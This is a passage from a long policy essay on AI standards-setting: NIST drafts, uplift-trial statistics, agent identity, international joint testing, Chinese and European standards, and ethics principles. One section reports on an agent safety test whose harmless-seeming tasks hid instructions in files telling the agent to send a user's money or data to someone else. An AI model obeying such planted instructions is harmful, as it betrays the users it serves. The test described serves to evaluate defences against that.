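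For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found difficulties ranging from study design to interpreting the results. Practitioners are working on remedies, including shared libraries of tasks and testing software with numbered versions, which would let a later team repeat a study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework based on four kinds of validity. Researchers would have to ask whether their statistics support the conclusion, whether the model caused the difference, whether the task measures the intended skill, and whether the result would hold elsewhere. A further principle covers transparency and repeatability.

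Even a well-designed trial can be too small. In an invented example, researchers ask 80 beginners to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. Of the 40 who work without the model, 8 succeed, compared with 14 of the 40 who have it.

Gain: 14/40 − 8/40 = 35% − 20% = 15 percentage points

Standard error: √(0.20 × 0.80/40 + 0.35 × 0.65/40) ≈ 0.098, or 9.8 points

95% interval: 15 ± 1.96 × 9.8 ≈ −4 to +34 points

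The result is consistent with the model slightly hindering beginners, but also with it enabling a third of them to succeed when they would otherwise have failed. The developer could truthfully report either that its model produced 75% more successes or that the trial found no statistically significant effect.

If a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a measured gain of 10 points or more, whether a model needed them would depend a good deal on luck. If the true gain were 15 points, about one in four trials of this size would still show a gain below 10. If the model added nothing, about one in six would show a gain of 10 or more.

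The standard would also have to specify how to handle the uncertainty. If it requires safeguards only when the trial proves a gain of at least 10 points, this model does not need them, because the interval extends down to −4. That rule would encourage developers to run small trials, which are rarely conclusive. If the developer must instead show that the gain is below 10 points, the model needs safeguards, because the interval extends up to 34. This second rule seems better where the possible harm is severe, since it gives the developer a reason to collect more evidence.

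However, narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 600 people in each group, 15 times as many. Recruiting 1,200 beginners for weeks of laboratory work would be hard, and the developer might have replaced the model by the time the study ended.

Choosing the comparison group is also difficult. Under AI 800-1, developers should account for the tools attackers already have, including existing models. If each new model adds 4 points to what people could do with the previous one, a developer could release five in a row without any of them reaching the 10-point limit, even though together they add 20 points. A threshold therefore needs a fixed baseline as well as a large trial.

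### Shared tests and home-made ones

In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced a voluntary testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. Anyone with suitable data that nobody else can get may offer it as a test, and developers may submit models. NIST keeps the data in an isolated system so no developer can train a model on the questions. It plans to publish the scores on a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty.

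In its road map, NIST (2026) aims for hundreds of tests, but the programme started with three and results from a single model. The initial tests measure how well models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they reveal little about misuse or loss of control, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the programme as focused on safety. For future standards, the method is probably more important than the subjects tested, because a neutral host with hidden data and common scoring addresses several of the problems that make results hard to compare.

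NIST is also working on tests that organisations design for themselves. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) introduces a four-stage method for this. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The hypothetical hospital could use the method to build an assessment around its own patients' messages. It would learn more about its chatbot than it would from a leaderboard, but it could not easily compare its results with those of a hospital that had designed a different test.

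### Agents

An AI agent can send emails, run programs or spend money, so people need to know who gave it access and what it may do. NIST launched an initiative on AI agent standards on 17 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The initiative is a programme of work and does not itself set requirements. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST will support industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, encourage open-source protocols for agents, and research agents' security and identity.

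The work on identity is the most concrete so far. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper that consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent should have a permanent identity or a new one for each task, and how to issue and revoke the cryptographic keys that prove it. If the hospital has an agent move appointments using a nurse's login, the agent can probably also open medical records, and nobody can tell from the log whether the agent or the nurse took an action. The hospital could instead give the agent its own identity, with access only to the calendar.

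Standards bodies can write a standard for checking an AI agent's access keys before measurements of AI improve, because a computer can check whether a key is valid without anyone knowing how capable the agent is or what it will try to do. However, an agent with a valid key can still mishandle what the key gives it access to, such as a user's calendar.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the paper, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions that early participants may help shape the standards before these affect procurement and supervision. The firm has an interest in saying so but is probably right, which means that companies with lawyers available for this work will have more influence than the nurse or her patients. In November NIST (2026) also published a draft vocabulary for attacks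 on agents and defences against them, intended as a basis for later standards.

### Cybersecurity and incidents

The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The project's web page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, lists three areas: protecting AI systems, defending against attackers who use AI, and using AI for defence. The second area applies even to companies with no AI of their own. NIST held three online working sessions on the draft in spring 2026.

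IR 8621, the report on the May 2026 incident workshop, records participants' views and is not guidance. Besides the plans described earlier, NIST lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents as areas for future work. This work could eventually improve the tests too, because a developer that knows what went wrong after release can check whether its tests showed any sign of the problem. gHale (2026) reports in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that NIST and two US security agencies have also published voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing highly capable agents.

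Most of NIST's documents on advanced models and agents are still drafts.

| NIST's work | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse of models | Second draft; comments closed in March 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmarks | Published |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift | First draft; comments open until 22 February 2027 |
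| AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Custom evaluations | First draft; comments closed in October 2026 |
| AI Technology Evaluation | Shared tests with hidden data | Launched in July 2026, in the first of four phases |
| Concept paper on agents | Identity and authorisation | Comments closed in April 2026 |
| SP 2400-102e2026 | Terms for attacks and defences | First draft; comments open until 18 December 2026 |
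| IR 8596 (Cyber AI Profile) | Cybersecurity | Draft; NIST is reviewing comments |
| IR 8621 | Workshop on incidents | Published in November 2026 |

### How much time zero drafts can save

None of these documents is a standard in the strict sense, because no consensus body has approved them. NIST's zero drafts are meant to speed up that approval. After consulting the public, NIST chose two initial topics: the documentation of models and datasets, and testing. For testing, it first published an outline and promised to consider comments received by 12 September 2025 when writing the draft. NIST wants an overall framework that fits with ISO/IEC's standards on AI testing and helps people choose suitable tests, but does not supply the tests.

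The method can save time at the start, because an ISO working group normally writes its draft from scratch and could work faster from a nearly complete text. If the group can also skip the committee stage, it saves at least eight more weeks. The voting periods stay the same. The total time saved depends on whether other countries accept a text written by an American agency. If they want to rewrite it, NIST's months of preparation will have made the process longer.

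Zero drafts more clearly help people outside the usual committees, since anyone can email suggestions to NIST without joining a national delegation. But NIST decides which suggestions to adopt, and nobody votes until the text reaches a standards body. Faster drafting also can't help much where the science is missing. For example, even with an excellent outline, a committee could not say how large an uplift trial should be for a model going on sale in six weeks.

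### Europe's code of practice

The EU has taken a different shortcut, using a code of practice published in July 2025 as a stopgap. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply the following month, when no harmonised standards covered them. Developers of the most powerful models may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

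Independent experts wrote the code in less than a year, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. EN 18286, the first standard for high-risk systems, took more than three years from the Commission's original request to publication. The experts saved much of that time by not holding national ballots.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, each developer writes its own framework for managing "systemic risks", such as loss of control or help with weapons. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which covers who within the company is responsible for these risks. Developers must assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.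 It is useful for someone else to check the risk owner's judgement if, for example, she will be paid a bonus for launching a new model on time.

The Commission published this analysis, with a detailed checklist, in October 2026, more than a year after the code. Assigning responsibility ought to be one of the easier parts, because other safety-critical industries have done it for decades. Those industries offer much less help in deciding how much uplift is too much. The code has each developer define and justify its own risk levels there, so it resembles a management system standard more than a product standard.

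### Too early or too late

The case for waiting is that a bad method is hard to remove once a standard contains it. When a law or contract refers to the standard, a company has to justify using a better test but not the outdated one. Developers also have a reason to train their models for any test they know is coming. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), linked to the AI 800-2 draft six months after the draft's release, so even a mistake in an American draft could soon affect testing in other countries.

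However, developers keep testing while the committees wait. Without a common limit, each developer has to choose its own, as under the European code. Given the invented trial's results, a developer with a limit of 10 points would add safeguards, while one with a limit of 20 would release the same model without them. Either could also change its limit after a disappointing result. A flawed public test at least lets outsiders see the flaws and compare the models.

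The argument for waiting is strong for pass marks but much weaker for terms and reporting. Medicine has had a common checklist for reporting randomised trials, called CONSORT, since 1996. It lists what researchers should disclose but doesn't specify which treatment to test or how large an effect to require. A similar rule for AI would require the developer in the example to publish not only the 75% but also the figures of 8 and 14 out of 40, the interval, the baseline and the participants' experience. It would lock in very little and make bad methods easier to spot. SC 42 could start on such a standard now and issue test procedures later as Technical Specifications instead of full standards.

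However, reporting rules do not prevent anyone from releasing a dangerous model. If a government believes that a model could help somebody kill thousands of people, it cannot reasonably wait for a trial with 1,200 beginners. It may have to set a cautious limit based on poor evidence and accept that it will hold back some harmless models. That decision belongs in law more than in an ISO standard, because a government can correct its mistake without having to wait for a ballot of national bodies, and voters can hold it responsible.

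## Do countries agree on AI standards?

Countries agree fairly well on the vocabulary of AI standards, less well on how organisations should manage risk, and hardly at all on legal limits. American and European law both define AI much as the OECD does. NIST, SC 42 and the Chinese authorities all want organisations to identify risks, address them and keep monitoring the system. But governments apply their rules on advanced AI to very different sets of models.

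| Jurisdiction | What brings a model or service under the rules |
|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 training operations |
| California | SB 53 applies above 10^26 training operations, mainly to companies with revenue over $500 million |
| US federal government | The voluntary programme covers models with strong hacking abilities, according to a secret benchmark |
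| China | The rules on generative AI cover services for the public, whatever the model's size |

A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train is subject to the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but not to California's law.

China also sets the kind of pass marks that NIST and ISO/IEC have avoided. In 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued basic security requirements for generative AI services. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Many of the forbidden answers are political, including those that go against "core socialist values". A government can evidently set precise limits once it has decided what is unacceptable, but few other countries would want to copy China's.

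### What a match in a crosswalk means

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one document to those of another. A company that follows the AI RMF can use one to see how much of its work also counts towards Japan's guidelines, for example. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists more than ten. Other organisations, including government bodies in Japan and Singapore, supplied most of them. Microsoft supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001. NIST reviews each submission but warns that a listing is not an endorsement and does not imply that either document covers everything in the other.

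Matches between AI frameworks and standards can be loose. Govern 1.7 in NIST's framework is the outcome that an organisation has procedures for phasing out AI systems safely. NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, which Japan's AI Safety Institute supplied in September 2024, matches it to two items in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business about giving stakeholders the necessary information after a system or service ends. The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk on NIST's website matches it only to guidance on operation and monitoring, most of which is about keeping the system running.

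Suppose the invented hospital retires its chatbot. To phase it out safely, the hospital should make sure that staff can answer 5,000 messages a week without it and that the supplier does not keep patients' data. The hospital could do both without telling patients about the change. It could also tell every patient but have no staff ready to answer them, or monitor the chatbot perfectly until the last day but have no plan for switching it off. The crosswalk helps the hospital find the relevant passages, but the hospital still has to read them and do whatever is missing.

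The Japanese crosswalk covers 39 topics and marks 33 of them "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means only that the comparison identified no major conceptual differences. An earlier table of terms, NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, gives reason for caution about treating these entries as agreement. It records that the Japanese guidelines do not define explainability, interpretability or privacy and do not clearly mention resilience. Yet the later table notes no differences on any of these topics, perhaps because the guidelines left too little to compare.

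Some crosswalks are much coarser. The revised table for ISO/IEC 23894 on NIST's website matches entire functions of the AI RMF to lists of clauses. NIST's (2023) crosswalk for AI Verify, a Singaporean testing framework, matches the whole category Govern 1 to checks under nine headings, from transparency to data governance. A second Singaporean crosswalk, which NIST (2025) published in May, covers the Generative AI Profile.

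The US rewrite could make these tables out of date. For example, NIST and Japan both emphasise the diversity of the people who manage AI risks, but that point of agreement will disappear if NIST deletes Govern 3.1 from the final SI RMF 2.0.

### Getting the same result in different countries

Countries can manage risk in slightly different ways without much harm, but they cannot share a pass mark if the same model gets different scores in each. In November 2024 several governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, partly to address this problem. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI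 Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator.

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first joint test. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same benchmark of school mathematics problems. The US institute measured 96.4% correct answers, while Singapore's measured 89.9%, almost three times the error rate. After sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, the institutes found that their software extracted the final answers differently and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. The UK's was 94.8%.

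The institutes deliberately used different prompts in a reading test. The UK gave the model basic instructions and no examples, Singapore added four examples, and the US wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step.

| Institute | Score on the reading test |
|---|---|
| UK | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 77.5 |
| US | 82.7 |

If a standard had required a score of 80 without specifying the prompt, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore. None of the institutes made a mistake. The British and Singaporean scores measure how the model does with little help, and the American score is closer to what it can do with careful instructions. A committee would have to decide which of these matters. For a dangerous ability, it is probably what the model can do with careful instructions, since an attacker can write them too.

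The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

The third, on AI agents, had one part on cybersecurity and another on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the second part, which used 158 tasks, half on each risk, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless requests, such as reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to someone else. An agent that refused the harmless request also failed, so it could not score well by refusing everything.

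The organisers first had to remove several sources of variation. In some of the original tests, a language model simulated the tools, such as an email program, and its responses could change between runs, so the organisers wrote fixed versions instead. Two other models graded the agents, and people who knew each language checked the grades. These checks were sensible because the developer of one grading model says it supports only English.

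In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends always scoring answers the same way, but allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to measure the most each can do. The guidance covers only how to run existing automated tests. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so the members have not agreed on what score would make a model too dangerous to release.

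Even a shared testing method may be hard to apply to the most dangerous abilities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises an essay in which Canada's institute says evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is reasonable, but another country can then repeat those tests only if the evaluators trust it with the questions.

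### ISO, IEC and ITU

ISO, IEC and the ITU have worked together mainly on coordination. With IEEE and other partners, they launched a database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. The database will help companies find the right document, though its size suggests a good deal of overlap among the documents.

On 2 December 2025 the three organisations issued the Seoul Statement at a summit in South Korea. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists four commitments: to take account of how technology and society interact, to better understand how standards affect human rights, to include more people in the work, and to cooperate with companies on training. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reports about 270 participants from 49 countries.

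The statement is about a page long and has no deadlines, tests or limits. The organisations, rather than national delegations, made the commitments, so delegations can still vote against any draft that would carry them out. A delegation that wants a clause on human rights can now quote the statement in support, which may help a little.

### The American strategy

NIST wrote *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) in response to an executive order by President Biden. The plan called for international standards based on science and consensus, and for help so that more countries could take part in writing them. It also served American interests. A 2023 US government strategy had warned that competitors were using technical standards for authoritarian purposes.

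The Trump administration is more direct about the competition. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) said one aim of its Information Technology Laboratory was to "position the U.S. to dominate in the AI technical standards arena". CAISI's aims included shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI" and tracking strategic competition with China. NIST also linked the zero drafts to the AI Action Plan's instruction to "vigorously advocate" in standards bodies for approaches that promote innovation. The project opens the drafting to more people, and it also means that the first text the committee sees is American.

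The United States has only one vote in SC 42, so it has to persuade other countries with useful drafts and research. Open talk of dominance makes this harder because it gives other delegations a reason to distrust even a good draft.

The same tension exists in the testing network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network's guidance builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2, so the US has had considerable influence. But the advice is mostly about matters such as choosing questions and checking software, and a Chinese laboratory could follow it without political difficulty. The US remains a member of the network but is not listed as a participant in the second and third joint tests.

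### China's standards

The Chinese state has a more direct role. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* explains that the Standardization Administration of China represents the country in ISO and IEC, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology represents it in the ITU. National standards marked GB are mandatory and those marked GB/T are voluntary. GB/Z documents give technical guidance, often for technologies that are still changing.

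By December 2025, China had planned 344 AI standards, 64 more than in July, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work. Of the 344, 136 were national standards and the rest were for particular sectors.

China's GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content, is one of the few mandatory AI standards. It took effect on 1 September 2025 and requires both labels that people can notice and hidden labels in a file's metadata, which identify the content as AI-generated and name the service that produced it. The standard is unusually detailed. For example, the height of a label's text on a picture must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side, and an audio label can be the Morse code rhythm for "AI". The EU's AI Act also requires machine-readable marks on generated content but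 does not prescribe a format, so a company that sells an image generator in both markets cannot assume that one label will satisfy both sets of rules.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is closer to the AI RMF because it is guidance, not a mandatory standard. TC260 published the first version in 2024 and the second in 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the second version added principles for grading risks. The third came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua.

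TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into those inherent in AI, those from its use, and secondary effects. It has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, and one of its five principles is to prevent loss of control. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI systems have begun to improve themselves and asks whether humans will be able to predict and control the speed and direction of progress. American and European researchers have the same worry. TC260 also calls innovation the first priority, and the White House would presumably agree.

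### China in SC 42 and the ITU

More than 100 Chinese experts take part in SC 42, and Chinese experts lead two of its five working groups. By December 2025 they had led work on six published documents and were leading five more, roughly a tenth of SC 42's projects. One of the published documents, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers the controllability of automated AI systems, which is directly relevant to loss of control.

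Chinese committees also use international texts at home. GB/T 46347-2025, a standard for grading how well organisations manage AI risk, draws on ISO/IEC 23894. European bodies adopted the same document in 2024. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) points out that a company that has used it in Europe may therefore be able to reuse much of its work in China. But the Chinese committee added its own scoring system and levels. Although the standard is voluntary, SESEC expects big Chinese customers to start asking suppliers for these assessments.

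A planned Chinese standard on the risks of generative AI departs further from its international counterpart, ISO/IEC TS 25568. China leads the work on the international document, and employees of Alibaba Cloud contribute to both. They borrowed the international draft's structure for the Chinese standard, but one of them told a meeting in December 2025 that the international draft's technical specifications were unlikely to suit China directly. The changes would be too large for the Chinese standard to count even as a modified adoption. Many Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the national standard before the international one.

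The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. Countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy, so a standard that permits extensive surveillance could become policy in countries that had little part in writing it.

### Why Europe writes its own

The EU agrees with the rest of the world on much of the vocabulary and process, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have adopted several ISO/IEC standards unchanged. The EU is more selective about standards that will have legal force. For the AI Act, the Commission cited EN 18286 because ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the law's aims.

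Under a 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation law, only national standards bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area can make the main decisions on European standards that the Commission requests. Without this rule, foreign companies could have helped decide what counts as compliance with European law. That concern is fair, but the rule may mean that a small software company outside Europe that already follows an ISO standard has to do a second set of paperwork. It also gives other governments an example to follow when they want their own local rules.

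### Can standards support cooperation between rivals?

Peter Cihon, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known case for common standards in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). He argued that international standards can spread safe practices across borders, because companies adopt them to reach foreign markets and trade rules encourage governments to use them. Standards can also build trust between states and between researchers, who can check one another's claims more easily if they document and test systems in the same way. But he found that the AI standards then under development concentrated on market efficiency and ethics, and he urged AI researchers to join standards committees and contribute their knowledge of safety.

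The spread of ISO/IEC 23894 to both Europe and China supports the first part of his argument, as does a meeting in Beijing in April 2026. Officials and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba discussed the problems Chinese firms have abroad because their practices do not match international standards, and concluded that standards had become critical for access to foreign markets. China therefore has a commercial reason to keep international standards working, even if it disagrees with American policy.

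The argument against Cihon is that countries in strategic competition will agree only on standards with little content. A delegation can accept a clause requiring organisations to assess their risks, but has reason to resist a limit that would keep its own country's models off the market. Once enough delegations remove what they dislike, only procedures remain. Zhu, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, warns that ISO and IEC may lose importance as nationalism erodes professionalism.

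Recent events support this too. Besides the American talk of dominance and the Chinese departure from TS 25568, the two countries are working separately on how AI agents identify themselves. NIST has published a concept paper on this, and China has issued seven guidance documents on connecting agents, including one on identity codes, according to an ANSI newsletter on Chinese standards. If the two systems are incompatible, an American company's purchasing agent might be unable to prove to a Chinese supplier's agent that it has permission to place an order. ANSI also reports the launch in Shanghai of a World AI Cooperation Organization, which could become another place to negotiate rules.

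However, rivalry only partly explains why the standards lack content. The United States and Japan are close allies, yet neither the AI RMF nor Japan's guidelines set a general pass mark. The institutes in the first joint test were on good terms but got different results on a set of school mathematics problems. Without reliable measurements, even friendly countries would find it hard to agree on limits.

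The second part of Cihon's argument, about trust, has been tested less, because the network has run its joint tests only among partners and China is not a member. A Chinese institute could repeat the 2024 pilot with an American one, using an open model and the same public mathematics problems. Neither side would have to reveal secrets, and both would learn whether they could get the same score before trying to agree on anything more sensitive.

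## Can standards committees reach consensus on ethics?

The United States, China and the EU disagree about limits on AI, but they have endorsed many of the same ethical principles. The OECD adopted five in May 2019: AI should benefit people and the planet; respect human rights and democratic values; be transparent and explainable; be robust, secure and safe; and have someone accountable for it. A month later the G20, which includes China, accepted principles drawn from this list. In May 2024 OECD members, including the United States, revised the text to add a reference to misinformation and a call for ways to override or safely shut down a system that threatens undue harm. In July 2025 the US government told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF.

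UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has a longer text, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. All 193 members adopted it in November 2021, when the United States was not a member. It has four values and ten principles, and in places it goes further than the OECD's list, for example by ruling out the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China, whose police run one of the world's largest camera networks, accepted this. UNESCO cannot enforce the text, so each government decides for itself whether its cameras count as mass surveillance.

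### What 84 guidelines had in common

Companies, professional associations and campaign groups were writing principles too. To find out whether these groups agreed, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena collected 84 documents for *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019). They used four web pages that listed such guidelines, searched Google, followed citations, and added new documents until 23 April 2019. One researcher tagged the texts with 3,457 labels, and two researchers then grouped the 1,180 labels that concerned ethics into eleven principles.

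| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | How interpretations differed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Disclose the source code, the use of data, the system's limits, or only that AI is in use |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Prevent bias, or let people challenge decisions |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Avoid it at all costs, or weigh it against benefits |
| Responsibility | 60 | Developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry |
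| Privacy | 47 | Technical protection, or new laws |
| Doing good | 41 | For customers, for society, or for all sentient creatures |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Freedom from surveillance, or freedom to flourish |
| Trust | 28 | Build public trust, or warn against too much of it |
| Sustainability | 14 | Protect the environment, or keep a system's results valid over time |
| Dignity | 13 | Undefined, but linked to human rights or to limits on automated classification |
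| Solidarity | 6 | A strong social safety net, or limits on data practices that focus on individuals |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. But the documents differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered, whom or what they applied to, and how to carry them out. Some of the advice also conflicts. For instance, collecting more data about more people can reduce bias, but this is hard to reconcile with giving those people more control over their data.

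The counts probably overstate the agreement. The researchers placed everything from consistency to redress under justice and fairness, so a company that promised consistent results and a trade union that demanded compensation would both have counted toward the 68. They also searched in only five European languages, so they could not have included a guideline published only in Chinese. No African or South American country had a document of its own in the collection.

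### Agreement on words

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that shared principles can hide deep political disagreement. It compared AI with medicine, where a short list of principles has been quite useful. Doctors share the goal of patient health and have a legal duty to act in their patients' interests. They can draw on centuries of professional norms. Ethics committees help them turn principles into rules for difficult cases, and licensing boards can punish doctors. AI developers had much less of all this. They answer first to shareholders, and no one in an AI project has the priority that patients have in medicine.

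Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" also make consensus difficult. Philosophers call them essentially contested concepts, because reasonable people interpret them according to their own politics and philosophy. Everyone can sign a vague principle while interpreting it differently. The disagreement returns when an engineer has to build something, and by then the people who signed may no longer be available to resolve it.

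Agreement on a principle therefore does not justify the detailed rules a committee later derives from it. Suppose every delegation accepts that hiring software must be fair, and the committee then requires equal approval rates for men and women. It cannot defend this clause by citing the earlier agreement, because some delegations may have meant equal error rates. As the loan example showed, the two can be incompatible. The committee has to argue for the clause separately, and may find that it has no consensus.

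Mittelstadt's comparison is less unfavourable to AI now than in 2019, because the EU's AI Act has created some of the missing duties and penalties. His main argument has held up better. According to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), many AI ethicists now agree that a focus on high-level principles is insufficient at best. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper about ethics in software engineering, notes that practitioners generally know the principles but have trouble applying them, and that principles can conflict with no indication of which takes priority.

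### From a value to a test

Committees can avoid the disagreement by standardising how an organisation deals with values and letting the organisation choose the values itself. IEEE published the best-known attempt, IEEE 7000, in September 2021, and ISO and IEC adopted it the following year. It sets out a process for designing any system, with or without AI. The invented hospital could use it for its chatbot.

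The project team would first describe what the chatbot will do and where, and identify everyone it could affect, including patients, staff, and relatives who share a patient's phone. The relatives are easier to overlook because they never use the chatbot themselves.

Next, the team would ask these stakeholders, or people who can speak for them, what benefits and harms they expect. IEEE 7000 has the team consider the system using several ethical theories, because each draws attention to different things. Utilitarianism concerns the consequences for everybody. Duty ethics concerns rules that people should keep even when breaking them would be useful. Virtue ethics concerns character, so the team might ask whether nurses who only approve drafts will lose the habit of listening to patients. The team then groups the answers under core values and ranks those values.

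The team then turns the values into "ethical value requirements", and turns those into technical requirements that engineers can implement and test. It keeps a record linking each step to the one before.

| Step | Entry in the hospital's record |
|---|---|
| Value | Privacy |
| Concern | A relative could read a test result on the patient's locked phone |
| Ethical value requirement | Alerts must not reveal health information |
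| System requirement | The alert shows only "You have a new message" |
| Test | Send 200 sample replies; no medical text may appear on the locked screen |

A patients' representative can use this record to find out what the hospital did about her concern. Two years later, an engineer who wants to make the alerts more informative can use it to see why they contain so little.

Ranking the values is the hard part. If a reply tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, an alert that hides the text to protect her privacy could delay her by an hour, so safety is a reason to show it. IEEE 7000 requires a hospital to address this conflict, make a decision and record its reasons, but it does not rank safety and privacy, so another hospital could make the opposite choice and conform equally well.

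This is probably why IEEE's voters could agree on the text. But even a procedure can divide a committee, as the German and British objections to SC 42's ethics template showed.

### A standard for ethicists

The European standard EN 18274:2026 covers the competences of AI ethicists, the people who give advice on ethics. It sorts these competences into knowledge, skills and attitudes and links them to the tasks of the job, according to EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry. The standard contains both requirements and recommendations. BSI's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026) adds that ethicists need a strong understanding of European values and fundamental rights, and that the standard also covers how companies, government agencies and non-profit organisations can fit the role into their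 work.

The reference to European values gives the committee a partial answer to Mittelstadt. The EU's treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights already list values that governments have ratified, so the committee did not have to work out from scratch what an ethicist should care about. But the Charter protects both privacy and the freedom to conduct a business, so ethicists who know it well can still disagree about a particular product.

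EVS lists no EU directive or regulation for EN 18274, so employing a qualified ethicist does not give a company a presumption of conformity. The standard also gives the ethicist no power, so an ethicist at a recruitment company could advise against releasing a biased program and be overruled. Mittelstadt warned that employees who put the public interest before their company's often suffer serious personal consequences, and a list of competences does little to protect them.

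### Who decides for people outside the room?

Critics of the European system argue that committees make value choices for people who have no say. When Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened her inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, cites the standards' place in EU law as a reason for concern.

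Committee members have a reason to accept a consensus standard even if they dislike it, because they had a chance to object. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program had no such chance, and if the program follows a cited standard, the presumption of conformity also makes it harder for an authority to act on her complaint. Having no chance to object would hardly matter for a screw thread standard, because almost everyone wants screws to fit, but employers and applicants have opposing interests in how often hiring software makes each kind of mistake.

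The system would be easier to defend if the committees roughly represented the people their standards affect. For its report *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, tried to find out who belongs to JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, so the group searched mainly on LinkedIn. It found 143 people who said they were involved or whom others described as involved.

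| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55%. Corporate Europe Observatory counts the consultancies on the corporate side because they may represent clients they do not have to name. Without the consultancies, companies are the largest group but not a majority.

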